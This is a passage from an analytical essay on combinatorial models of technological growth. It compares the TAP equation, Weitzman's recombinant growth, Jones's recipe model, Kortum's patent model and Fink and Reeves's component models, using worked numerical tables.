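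Bellina and colleagues explain the patent record without ageing. Each patent carries codes for the technologies it uses, and they treat the patent as a combination of those codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until about 1980. Since the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of codes, linear growth in codes gives exponential growth in patents. In this version, patents do not become components themselves, which removes the feedback that causes the blow-up. The growth in patents then depends on how fast new codes appear, a rate the model takes from the data.

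### More research effort

The TAP equation has no term for researchers. New items depend only on the existing ones and on the success rates, so any conclusion about research effort requires an interpretation. One could treat the success rate as the share of combinations that people try in a step multiplied by the share of those that work (the viable fraction). More research effort would then raise the first share. Cortês and colleagues do not interpret the success rate this way. They calculated how long the blow-up takes when starting from two items with no losses.

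| Success rate | Steps until the blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7,800 |
| 0.01 | 85 |
| 1 | 5 |

The first hundredfold increase in the success rate makes the process 92 times as fast, and the second makes it only 17 times as fast. (The last wait should be four steps, going by the sequence 2, 3, 7, 127. The table probably counts the starting point.) The rate cannot increase further, because it cannot exceed 1. Even at that rate the process takes several steps, because nobody can use AB as a part until AB exists, so the length of a step sets the minimum time. If it takes a month to make and test something new, the blow-up comes within half a year, and if it takes ten years, the blow-up takes decades.

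More effort can raise the success rate only as far as the share of combinations that work. If one in a hundred works, the rate cannot exceed 0.01, and a process that starts from two items will take at least 85 steps to blow up, however many researchers there are. This limit matters less as components accumulate. Starting from ten items, the blow-up takes only four steps at a success rate of 0.01 and 20 steps at 0.0001.

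The continuous version has no minimum wait. A new item can enter further combinations the moment it appears, so a millionfold increase in the success rate cuts the wait to a millionth. This seems unrealistic, since building and testing take some time however many people are available. In Li and colleagues' model of AI research, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it for further research prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Capability still grows faster than exponentially. With their illustrative values, its logarithm eventually rises by about 39% in each delay period.

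The equation also implicitly assumes that people try more and more combinations at each step, since the success rate stays the same while the number of possible combinations explodes. If every combination works, they have to try about 1.7 × 10³⁸ of them at the fourth step. If they could try only a fixed number per step, and a fixed share of these worked, the stock would grow by the same amount each time, following a straight line instead of a hockey stick. Cortês and colleagues suggest a "logistic" version of the equation, in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but leave it for future work. Weitzman's 1998 theory of growth was already built around the cost of testing ideas.

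## Limited capacity to test ideas: Weitzman's recombinant growth

The economist Martin Weitzman compared research to plant breeding. An agricultural research station crosses the varieties it already has, grows the offspring, and keeps the best as parents for later crosses. The existing varieties allow plenty of crosses, but testing each one takes land, labor and a growing season. Weitzman argued that research in general faces the same limit. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts another of his examples, Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison could easily think of materials to try, but most of the work was in testing them, and he tried thousands with the rest of the apparatus before one worked.

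### One period of the model

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out Weitzman's equations in full. Time runs in periods, and A(t) is the number of useful ideas in period t. Ideas can combine in groups of any fixed size, but pairs are the simplest case. A ideas form C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 pairs, and researchers have already tried the pairs that were available in the previous period. The remaining pairs, which Weitzman calls hybrids, number

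H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t−1))

If the stock of ideas rises from 100 to 110, the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 to 5,995, creating 1,045 new hybrids to test.

Society spends an amount J on testing them, which is a share s of its total output Y. The spending per hybrid is J/H, and each hybrid succeeds with a probability π(J/H) that depends on this amount. The probability is zero if nobody spends anything. It rises with spending, but each extra dollar adds no more than the one before, and it can never exceed a ceiling of 1 or less. A ceiling below 1 plays the role of the viable fraction, since the remaining hybrids fail however much anyone spends on them. The number of ideas then grows by

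A(t+1) − A(t) = H(t) × π(J(t)/H(t))

If π were constant, this would resemble the pairs-only TAP equation, except that each pair would get one trial instead of a new chance every period. Growth would still keep accelerating, as Privileggi (2010) points out in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*. But in Weitzman's model, π falls when hybrids multiply faster than the budget, because each hybrid gets less money.

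Privileggi (2013), in *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, uses a specific formula for the probability, π(x) = βx/(1 + βx), where x is spending per hybrid and β measures how efficient research is. With this formula, the number of new ideas in a period is

βJ × H / (βJ + H)

βJ is the number of ideas the budget would produce if hybrids were unlimited. The result is always smaller than both βJ and H, and when one of them is much smaller than the other, the result is close to the smaller one. The following table compares a budget with βJ = 1,000 and one a hundred times as large.

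| Hybrids | New ideas | New ideas with 100 times the budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 99.9 | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 2 times |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 90,909 | 91 times |

With only 100 hybrids, the original budget is already enough to turn most of them into useful ideas, so the extra money adds few more. With a million hybrids, it increases the number of useful ideas nearly a hundredfold.

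### Why the cost of an idea settles

If the stock of ideas grows by a steady percentage each period, the number of new hybrids, each a pair of ideas, grows roughly with the square of the stock. Output cannot keep up because it depends on ideas in this economy, so spending per hybrid falls towards zero.

When spending per hybrid is very small, the probability of success is almost proportional to it. It is about π′(0) × J/H, where π′(0) is the slope of the probability curve at zero spending. Multiplying this by the number of hybrids gives the number of new ideas:

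H × π′(0) × J/H = π′(0) × J

The H cancels, which is why Jones objects that combinatorics drops out of the model in the long run. An idea now costs 1/π′(0) on average, whether there are a million hybrids or a trillion. The cost approaches this level quickly. Tsur and Zemel rewrote the model in continuous time, and in that version, with Privileggi's formula and pairs of ideas, the cost of an idea is

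(1/β) × [1 + 2/(2A − 3)]

This is three times the long-run cost with two ideas, about 12% above it with ten, and 1% above it with a hundred.

A constant cost makes growth exponential. Ideas raise output, a fixed share of output pays for research, and each dollar of research buys as many ideas as before. The growth rate depends on the share of output that goes to research, the share that goes to capital (machines and buildings), and the cost of an idea. If capital and knowledge are equally important in production, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of

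research share × capital share ÷ cost of an idea

Doubling both shares therefore doubles the growth rate. With Privileggi's illustrative values, research and capital each receive about 14% of output in the long run, and output doubles every 44 years. If ideas became a hundred times cheaper and the shares stayed the same, growth would be ten times as fast and output would double every 4.4 years.

The number of workers belongs in this formula too, because an idea raises every worker's productivity but costs the same however many there are. With these weights, tripling the workforce should raise the growth rate by about 70%. The population of the United States has roughly tripled in a century, yet growth in output per person has been very steady. If the model is right, something has offset the effect of population growth, and a rising cost of ideas is an obvious candidate.

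### From scarce ideas to scarce tests

Clancy's essay extends its example of 100 ideas, with 1% of pairs viable, over several periods. In each period the economy tests every pair it has not yet tried, at $1 million per test. The example counts only whole ideas. The last column shows the cost of each period's tests as a percentage of US output in 2020 ($21 trillion).

| Period | Ideas | Untried pairs | New ideas | Cost as a share of output |
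|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | 730% |
| 7 | 1.5 million | 1.2 trillion | 12 billion | 5.7 million % |

The economy can afford every test up to period 5, but in period 6 it cannot, even if it spends all its output on research. Each test costs $1 million and one in a hundred succeeds, so each new idea costs $100 million. If a period is a year, output of $21 trillion pays for 21 million tests, which produce 210,000 new ideas instead of the 1.5 million that running every test would produce. If output stayed at $21 trillion, the economy would find another 210,000 ideas every year, and the stock of ideas would grow linearly. Growth is exponential only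 because new ideas raise output, which pays for more tests.

The date of the shift depends little on the research budget. An economy that spent 3% of its output on research could afford 630,000 tests a year and would run short in period 5, only one period earlier than if it spent all of its output.

A hundredfold increase in the budget has an equally small effect on the date. Since $21 trillion is already the entire economy, such an increase would in practice mean cutting the cost of a test to $10,000, which artificial intelligence might make possible in some fields. The economy could then afford 2.1 billion tests a year, enough to cover the 153 million pairs of period 6 almost fourteen times over, but only one in 570 of the 1.2 trillion pairs in period 7. The increase therefore allows one more complete round of testing. After that, it yields a hundred times as many new ideas, 21 million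 a year instead of 210,000.

Even a millionfold increase in the budget would allow only two more complete rounds. The number of untried pairs in one period is roughly the square of the number in the previous period, divided by 20,000, so period 8 would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ of them. No realistic budget could cover every new pair for more than a few periods.

Jones and Williams represent the returns to parallel research by an exponent. In Clancy's example, the exponent is zero while the economy can afford every test, so extra money has no effect. Once it can no longer afford them all, the exponent is one, and doubling the money doubles the number of ideas found. The example does not account for researchers duplicating each other's work.

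This could explain why the historical record shows no singularity. The long stagnation and the takeoff would have happened while ideas were scarce, and the steady growth since then would have happened once there were more combinations than anyone could test. The second half of this account is more plausible than the first. Growth accelerates in the model only if the economy can test nearly every new combination, and it is hard to believe that medieval Europe did so. With 596 ideas, it would already have had more than 127,000 new pairs to try. If early societies tested only a small share of the possible combinations, their capacity to test ideas was already limiting growth, and the acceleration must have some other explanation.

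### When costs keep changing

Steady growth also requires the cost of an idea to settle at a constant level. In Clancy's example, this means that 1% of pairs always remain viable and a test always costs $1 million, but there is no strong reason to expect either. Ideas built from many earlier ideas may be harder to combine, but new ideas may also include better ways to search or test. Weitzman considered such cases and found three possible long-run outcomes.

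- Growth can halt if combining ideas becomes steadily harder. This also requires that ideas are important enough to production, since an economy that could grow simply by adding machines would not need new ones.
- Growth is steady and exponential if the cost of an idea settles at a constant level.
- Growth ends in a singularity, with output becoming infinite, if combining ideas becomes steadily easier.

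The result is sensitive to how the cost of an idea changes as ideas accumulate. Suppose that output is proportional to the number of ideas and that both initially grow at 2% a year. If the cost of an idea stays constant, output is about 7.4 times as high after 100 years. If the cost rises with the square root of the number of ideas, output is only four times as high and growth has slowed to 1% a year. Growth then keeps slowing towards zero, although ideas never stop arriving. If the cost falls with the square root of the number of ideas, output becomes infinite after 100 years.

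Smaller trends lead to the same outcomes more slowly. If the cost falls by just 7% each time the number of ideas doubles, the singularity arrives after about 500 years. Steady growth is therefore the boundary case between slowing down and exploding, and any lasting trend in costs eventually ends it. Weitzman's model shows what each trend would lead to but gives no way to predict the trend, so it is a poor guide to the distant future. Still, a century of steady growth suggests that the cost, relative to the resources available, has not changed rapidly in either direction.

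### Choosing how much to spend

Weitzman took the share of output that goes to research as given, whereas Tsur and Zemel let a planner choose it. The planner taxes households to pay for research, makes the results available to everyone, and aims for the best possible consumption over time, with less weight on the distant future. The model leaves out patents and competition between inventors. A private firm that could not capture the full benefit of an idea would presumably spend less on research than the planner.

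Research and capital investment draw on the same income, so the planner compares what a dollar adds to output in each use. When capital is scarce relative to knowledge, a dollar adds more as capital, and the planner spends nothing on research. When capital is abundant relative to knowledge, the planner may put all output into research for a while and let people live off the existing capital. An economy that keeps growing eventually reaches a path along which the two uses are equally productive, and both knowledge and capital increase. In the long run, research spending on this path settles at a constant share of output. Weitzman's assumption of a fixed share is therefore reasonable for a mature economy but can be badly wrong for one that is just starting.

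Some economies never reach this path. Growth can last only if the long-run return on investment is higher than the rate at which people discount the future. With Privileggi's values, the return is 5.6% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and the long-run cost of an idea is about 81 units of output. If an idea cost 156 units or more, the return would be at most 4%, and the planner would eventually stop research. Tsur and Zemel mention corruption, excessive bureaucracy and weak property rights as possible reasons for such a failure. A gift of capital would help only until the economy had used it up, and then the economy would stagnate again.

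An economy that meets the condition can still stagnate if it starts with too little capital. For any initial stock of ideas, there is a threshold amount of capital below which the planner never finds it worthwhile to start lasting growth. Outside capital can make a permanent difference to an economy below that threshold. Privileggi calculated some of these thresholds.

| Initial ideas | Capital needed for lasting growth |
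|---|---|
| 1.86 | 571 |
| 2.05 | 491 |
| 2.24 | 434 |

The threshold falls to zero at about 2.57 ideas, so the trap, taken literally, affects only an economy with fewer than three ideas. This is because the cost of an idea falls so quickly when A is small. For the trap to extend to 65 ideas, the long-run cost would have to be within 2% of the level that rules out growth. The threshold is mathematically sound, but with these formulas it explains little about poor countries, which have access to far more than three ideas. The condition on the cost of research is more relevant to them.

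Cheaper research also has a larger effect when the planner can choose how much to invest. With fixed shares, a hundredfold fall in the cost of an idea cuts the doubling time of output from 44 years to 4.4. If the planner can adjust the shares, the doubling time falls to about 16 months, because the return on investment becomes so high that research and capital together take 93% of output. People seem unlikely to accept living on the remaining 7% for the sake of much higher consumption later, so 4.4 years is probably the better guide.

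### What has to wait

While ideas are scarce, the length of a period limits how fast the stock can grow, as in the TAP equation. In Clancy's example, going from 100 ideas to 17,591 takes six periods, as long as the budget covers the tests. Having a thousand times as many laboratories would not reduce the number of periods, but faster tests would shorten each one.

Tsur and Zemel switched to continuous time because it is easier to analyze, but here too the switch removes the minimum wait, the only step that more money cannot speed up. The growth of knowledge at any moment equals research spending divided by the cost of an idea, so a hundred times the spending produces a hundred times as many ideas, even at the start. The early scarcity of combinations only makes each idea somewhat more expensive.

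Once hybrids are plentiful, resources are the limit in both versions. In period 6 of Clancy's example, the economy has 153 million untried pairs and can test 21 million a year, so at that rate the pairs would last more than seven years even if nobody used any of the new ideas as components. Testing then resembles Romer's search through chemical mixtures, in which no trial has to wait for the result of another. The remaining delay arises because the economy has to turn new ideas into output before it can fund more tests.

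The model has no chain of prerequisites that could delay this process. It treats all ideas alike, so testing a pair of recent, complicated ideas costs no more than testing a pair of old, simple ones. Weitzman's equations can therefore describe how fast the total number of ideas grows, but not how long it takes to reach a particular technology. An economy with a large enough budget could find 210,000 new ideas in a year without finding the amplifier, and its engineers still could not build the oscillator.

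## Ideas of unequal value: Jones's model of recipes

In Weitzman's model, all useful ideas are equally valuable. But producers normally use only the best idea they have for a given purpose, so some growth models track the quality of that best idea instead of the number of ideas.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum built a model to explain why research employment in American industry had risen sharply over forty years while the number of patents and the growth rate of productivity had stayed roughly constant. In his model, each new idea is a way of making some product, with a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Producers use the best of the K ideas drawn so far, and an inventor can patent a new idea only if it is more productive than that one.

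The Kth idea is a record with probability 1/K, since each of the K ideas is equally likely to be the best. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of about 7.5 records in the first thousand ideas and 14.4 in the first million. Records therefore arrive at a constant rate if the number of ideas grows by a steady percentage. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the paper, shows that this holds for any continuous distribution.

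The distribution does matter for productivity. For a constant flow of patents to produce steady percentage growth, the average patent must improve on the previous best by the same percentage, however good that best already is. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property. In a Pareto distribution, the share of ideas with productivity above x is x^(−β), so a higher β makes very good ideas rarer. Doubling the best productivity always takes 2^β times as many draws, and productivity grows at 1/β times the growth rate of K.

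Kortum cites econometric estimates of 1/β below 0.1. At 0.1, researchers need 1,024 times as many ideas to double productivity. He calculates that with values like these, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth.

### Thin tails and many recipes

Jones had two reservations about this model. It is not obvious why ideas should follow a Pareto distribution, and the model leaves out combinations. He replaced the Pareto distribution with a thin-tailed one, such as the normal, in which very high values are extremely rare. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives figures for a standard normal distribution. If the best productivity so far is 0, one new combination in two will beat it. At 1, about one in six will, and at 5, fewer than one in three million. If the number of draws grew only by a steady percentage, productivity growth would slow towards zero.

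Growth can continue if the number of draws rises much faster, and Jones proved a theorem that shows how much faster. Let p be the chance that the next recipe beats the best of the K recipes so far. As K increases, p falls, but K × p settles into a stable pattern of variation around an average of 1. This holds for almost any continuous distribution of recipe values.

The proof uses the chance that a new draw would beat a given recipe, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With K recipes, p is the smallest of these K chances, so it is at least m/K only if all of them are, which happens with probability (1 − m/K)^K. As K grows, this approaches e^(−m). After a million recipes, for example, the chance of a new record is typically around one in a million, with only a 5% probability that it is above three in a million.

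New records therefore become rarer at the same pace in every distribution, but the distributions differ in how high the best value climbs in the meantime. Jones's simplest case is the exponential distribution, in which the share of recipes with a productivity above x is e^(−θx), for some constant θ. If Z is the best productivity so far, then p is e^(−θZ). Setting K × e^(−θZ) equal to 1, its average value, gives

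Z ≈ ln K / θ

Jones calls components ingredients, and supposes that researchers have evaluated all 2ᴺ recipes that N of them allow. With K = 2ᴺ, the formula becomes

Z ≈ N × ln 2 / θ

Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and raises the productivity of the best one by a fixed amount. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity.

The result extends to the Weibull distribution, in which the share of recipes with productivity above x is e^(−x^β). Setting β = 1 gives an exponential distribution, and a higher β gives a thinner tail. The best productivity rises with N^(1/β), so its growth rate is the growth rate of N divided by β.

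| Distribution of productivity | Best productivity rises with | Result if N grows by a steady percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (extremely thin tail) | log N | A constant amount per year, so percentage growth slows |
| Normal | √N | Steady growth at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | N | Steady growth at the same rate as N |
| Lognormal | roughly e^√N | Accelerating growth |

Steady growth is less of a special case here than in Weitzman's model, because many common distributions produce it. But growth still depends heavily on which distribution is chosen. Clancy defends the normal distribution by arguing that a technology's productivity may be an average of many separate influences. If the influences instead multiply, as the efficiencies of a power station's boiler, turbine and generator do, the distribution is closer to lognormal, and growth would accelerate.

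### How researchers add ingredients

The number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated grows according to the equation

Ṅ = α × R^λ × N^φ

Ṅ is the number of ingredients added per year, R is the number of researchers, and α measures how productive they are. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. As ingredients accumulate, they become easier to evaluate if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Jones assumes that φ is below 1.

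Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate of ingredients, αR^λ/N^(1−φ). For this to stay constant, N^(1−φ) must grow as fast as R^λ. If a fixed share of the population works in research, the long-run growth rate of productivity is therefore

λ × population growth / (β × (1 − φ))

This formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. A one-off jump in the number therefore raises the level of productivity permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. Suppose that λ = 1, φ = 0, productivity has an exponential tail, and the number of researchers has long been growing by 1% a year. The number suddenly increases a thousandfold, then continues to grow by 1% a year.

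| Years after the jump | Productivity without the jump | Productivity with the jump | Annual growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 11 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 106 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1,719 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 7.4 | 6,390 | 1.2% |

Productivity eventually becomes a thousand times as high as it would have been, but its growth rate returns to 1%. In general, the eventual gain is 1,000 to the power λ/(β(1 − φ)). The gain is about 32-fold with a normal distribution, for which β is effectively 2, and a millionfold with an exponential distribution and φ at 0.5.

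If the number of researchers stayed constant instead, with φ at zero, they would add the same number of ingredients every year, so productivity would rise by a constant amount and its percentage growth would slow towards zero. Jones's model therefore has no feedback like the one in Weitzman's, where new ideas raise output and so pay for more research. Growth depends on the population continuing to grow.

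### The flow of valuable ideas

Jones proposes testing his model against Kortum's by the number of records per year. In both models, this is the number of new recipes multiplied by the chance, about 1/K, that each is a record. Kortum's K grows by a constant percentage, so the number of records per year is constant. In Jones's model, each added ingredient doubles K and produces an average of ln 2, or about 0.69, new records. If λ = 1 and φ = 0, the number of records per year is therefore proportional to the number of researchers and rises as that number grows.

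The average record also raises productivity by a smaller percentage as the number of ingredients grows. With an exponential tail, it adds a fixed amount, 1/θ, which is an improvement of about 1.4% when there are 100 ingredients but only 0.14% when there are 1,000. Steady growth therefore requires records to come more and more often.

Kortum's evidence was that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019, US inventors received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise in patents would have increased the growth rate about eightfold, which did not happen.

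Kortum and Jones disagree about whether to include foreign inventors. Kortum excluded them because most of their research takes place abroad, though he acknowledged that including them would have produced a clear upward trend. Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Jones's choice seems better for measuring growth, but even the domestic count has risen more than fourfold since 1985.

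Some of this rise may reflect changes in patent law rather than in the number of valuable ideas. To reduce the problem, Jones looked at 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. Patents increased in 121 of them, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6% a year. He also used a count of "breakthrough" patents that Bryan Kelly and three colleagues made by comparing the texts of patents to find those that differed from earlier ones but were related to later ones. This count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. But it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, whereas growth in output per person was steady throughout. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, but a paper doesn't have to improve on the best existing method to be published.

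More recent evidence also contradicts the trend Kortum set out to explain. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to census records of all US firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which earlier researchers often studied, but breakthrough patents per dollar rose even there. Fort and colleagues also found that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had not weakened, which makes it less likely that firms were simply patenting poorer ideas. They caution that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others may have become harder to find.

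These counts are fairly good evidence against a constant flow of valuable ideas, but much weaker evidence for Jones's explanation. The flow can rise even if K does not equal 2ᴺ. With a lognormal distribution, for example, steady growth requires the logarithm of K to rise with the square of time. The number of records per year then also rises, but by a constant amount instead of the constant percentage in Jones's model. Changes in the law have distorted the patent counts, so they can hardly be used to tell these two patterns apart.

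### Sorting recipes at no cost

The main objection to the model is that it leaves out the work of evaluating recipes. In the equation for Ṅ, effort adds ingredients, and the productivity of every recipe they allow then becomes known without further effort. With 100 ingredients already evaluated, adding one more creates about 1.3 × 10³⁰ new recipes. A machine that tested a billion recipes a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all, and twice as long for those added by the next ingredient.

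Jones replies that perhaps only the good ideas take time to evaluate, and researchers can quickly discard recipes like chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters often find the best move even though the number of possible lines of play grows extremely fast. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. If so, researchers need to spend time only on the records, and in the simplest version of the model the number of records per researcher is constant.

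This reply conflicts with the model's assumption that each recipe's productivity is an independent draw. A grandmaster can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values, so experience with one helps in judging another. But in Jones's model, a chemist who had tested a billion recipes would know nothing about the next one, even if it differed from a successful recipe by a single ingredient. The chemist could find the best recipe only by testing them all. Jones leaves correlation between recipes for future work, though he expects his results to hold if all but very similar recipes are nearly independent.

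Some kinds of correlation would make the search easy without changing the growth result. Suppose that each ingredient raises or lowers the productivity of every recipe by a fixed amount, whatever else the recipe contains. Researchers can then test each ingredient once and combine all those with a positive effect. This takes N tests instead of 2ᴺ, and the best productivity still rises in proportion to N. In real technologies, a part that is essential in one device may be useless in another, so how much of the search researchers can skip depends on how well they can predict a combination's value from what they already know.

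If researchers can't predict a recipe's productivity at all and each test takes effort, extra effort adds very little. Evaluating a thousand times as many recipes is equivalent to adding only about ten ingredients, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. If researchers had already evaluated every recipe from 100 ingredients, and productivity had an exponential tail, a thousand times as many evaluations would raise the best productivity by only 10%. Doubling it would take about 10³⁰ times as many. The gain is larger for an economy that has tested fewer recipes. After a billion recipes, equivalent to about 30 ingredients, a thousandfold increase raises the best productivity by a third.

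The following table compares how a permanent increase in research effort eventually affects productivity. The columns for free evaluation assume that λ = 1 and φ = 0, and the last column starts from the equivalent of 100 ingredients.

| Increase in effort | Free evaluation, exponential tail | Free evaluation, normal tail | Kortum's model with 1/β = 0.1 | Costly evaluation, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
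| 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.03 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 32 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 4 times | 1.2 times |

Steady growth also disappears when recipes are costly to evaluate. As Clancy points out, an economy can increase its resources for testing only exponentially, but steady growth requires the number of tested recipes to rise faster than that. If the number of evaluated recipes grows by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years, and each doubling is equivalent to adding one ingredient. With an exponential tail, productivity then rises by a constant amount per year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The cost of testing produces steady growth in Weitzman's model because a new idea is as useful as an old one, but it slows growth in Jones's model because each record is harder to beat than the last.

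Some economists think productivity does rise this way. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that in many countries and periods, total factor productivity, a measure of output for given amounts of labor and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year. That yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), whose first author is a different Jones, found strong evidence for the same pattern in the United States.

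If evaluating recipes takes resources, an exponential tail would explain constant yearly increases, but it also implies a constant flow of records, which the patent counts contradict. If evaluation is free, the extremely thin Gompertz tail would fit both the constant increases and the rising number of patents. So if Philippon's finding is right, the recipe model can still fit the data, but only with a different distribution from those that produce exponential growth.

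### The order of ingredients

None of these calculations includes a technology tree. Jones recognizes that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. He answers that new ideas can serve as ingredients, so researchers have to evaluate ingredients in a particular order. Jones writes in slides for a talk on the paper that "Nothing changes". This is true of the relation between N and the best productivity, because the best productivity depends only on how many ingredients researchers have evaluated. But the order can limit how fast N grows.

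Once a set of ingredients exists, enough researchers could test all its recipes in a single round, as with Romer's chemical mixtures, so the serial constraint applies to the ingredients. If each ingredient depended on the one before, only one could be added per round, no matter how many researchers there were. With an exponential tail, productivity would rise by the same amount each round, and its percentage growth would slow towards zero. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar studied a related model in which one new good appears per period, and they needed a Pareto tail to get steady growth.

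A real technology tree has many branches, so researchers can develop many ingredients in the same round. But the equation for Ṅ sets no limit on how many they can develop, which is why the thousandfold jump in researchers initially produces a growth rate of 1,000% a year. Suppose instead that a round of development and testing takes five years, and that the ingredients existing at the start of each round make possible at most an equal number of new ones. N could then at most double each round, which is growth of about 15% a year, and would take at least ten rounds, or 50 years, to become a thousand times as large, no matter how many researchers there were.

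## Products that need many components at once

In Jones's model, every combination of ingredients has some productivity, so a recipe still produces something when an ingredient is missing. But many real products don't work without all their parts. A heterodyne receiver, for example, receives nothing without its oscillator. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) modeled such products in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*. Their model has N possible components and a fixed list of products, each requiring a particular set of components. People collect components one at a time, always have enough copies of each, and can make a product once they have all its components.

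Suppose someone has collected n of the N components at random, and a product needs s of them. The chance that they have the first is n/N. If they do, the chance that they also have the second is (n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these s fractions gives the chance that they have all s components, which is roughly x^s, where x = n/N is the share of components they have.

| Share of components in hand | 3-part product | 10-part product | 50-part product |
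|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

The approximation overestimates the chance of making a product when there are few components in total. Fink and Reeves (2019), in *How much can we influence the rate of innovation?*, give the example of a child who knows half the alphabet. The exact chance that the child can write "banana", which has three different letters, is 11%, while the approximation gives 12.5%. For "orange", which has six, the exact chance is 0.7% and the approximation gives 1.6%.

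Most complex products therefore become possible late. The first half of the components makes only one in a thousand ten-part products possible, while the last tenth makes another 65% possible. Fink and colleagues proved that the share of s-part combinations that are products, averaged over all collections of a given size, is the same for every size. Larger collections make more products possible because they contain more combinations. Doubling a collection multiplies the number of s-part combinations by about 2^s.

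The condition is stricter than what most real technologies require, because the model allows no substitutes. A researcher quoted by the Complexity Science Hub, an institute in Vienna, compares technology to a scaffold on which many paths can lead to the same innovation. If each part of a ten-part product has one possible replacement, someone with half of all components has about a 1 in 18 chance of being able to make it, compared with 1 in 1,024 without replacements.

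### Which component to add next

Fink and colleagues define a component's usefulness as the number of products people can currently make that contain it. They measured it in three data sets: 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools.

Which component is most useful changes as the collection grows. A cook with all 381 ingredients can make 7,950 recipes that use cayenne and 4,801 that use cocoa. With only the first 127 ingredients in alphabetical order, from almond to fenugreek, the cook can make 43 recipes that use cayenne and 89 that use cocoa. Cayenne recipes have 10.6 ingredients on average and cocoa recipes have 7.2, so a small collection is more likely to lack something that a cayenne recipe needs.

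A cook with the small kitchen could have forecast this reversal. Tripling the number of ingredients multiplies the number of s-ingredient recipes containing cayenne by about 3^(s − 1), since cayenne is already one of the s ingredients. Applying this rule to the small kitchen's recipes gives a forecast of 3,569 recipes with cayenne and 1,485 with cocoa in the large kitchen. The order is right, though both figures are less than half the true ones. But 2,187 of the predicted cayenne recipes come from a single known recipe with eight ingredients, and without it the forecast would have put cocoa ahead. Such forecasts of what will matter later depend heavily on the few complex products people can already make.

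Fink and colleagues compared two strategies for choosing components. The short-sighted strategy adds whatever is most useful now, and the far-sighted one adds whatever will be most useful once the collection is complete. Both beat adding components in alphabetical order. The two strategies hardly differ for words, because the same letters are useful at every stage. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy makes about twice as many products possible at first, but the far-sighted one makes about twice as many possible later. For software, the short-sighted strategy makes ten times as many products possible early on, then falls behind. Reversals are most common in software, probably because the number of tools per product varies so much there.

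The software result needs some caution, because the data list the tools a product uses, whether or not it needs them. Google Analytics, which counts visitors to a website, appears in 749 of the 1,158 products, and most of those would presumably run without it.

### How far strategy can change the rate

The choice of component can matter a lot at a single step. Fink and Reeves report that the letters a to e make 28 words. Adding f raises the total to 46, while adding l instead raises it to 82. But when they averaged over every possible order of adding components, the number of makeable products depended only on how many components each product needs, not on which ones. They call this average the field's intrinsic rate, and inventors cannot change it by choosing components well.

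Two fields whose products have the same average size can have very different intrinsic rates. Fink and Reeves joined all the recipes into one list of 464,405 ingredients, then cut it into 55,000 artificial recipes averaging eight ingredients each. They did this three times, with different amounts of variation in length, and the number of makeable recipes followed their formulas. The formulas give these averages:

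| Length of recipes | With a quarter of ingredients | With half | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 0.8 | 215 | 23,700 |
| Moderate variation (binomial) | 30 | 551 | 24,200 |
| More variation (Poisson) | 136 | 1,007 | 24,700 |

The bottom row includes about 18 recipes with no ingredients, which a Poisson distribution allows. Early on, nearly all makeable products are simple, so a field with some very simple products starts much faster. The alphabetical kitchen shows the same effect. With a third of the ingredients, it can make 597 real recipes, but it would be expected to make only about seven if every recipe had the average number of ingredients.

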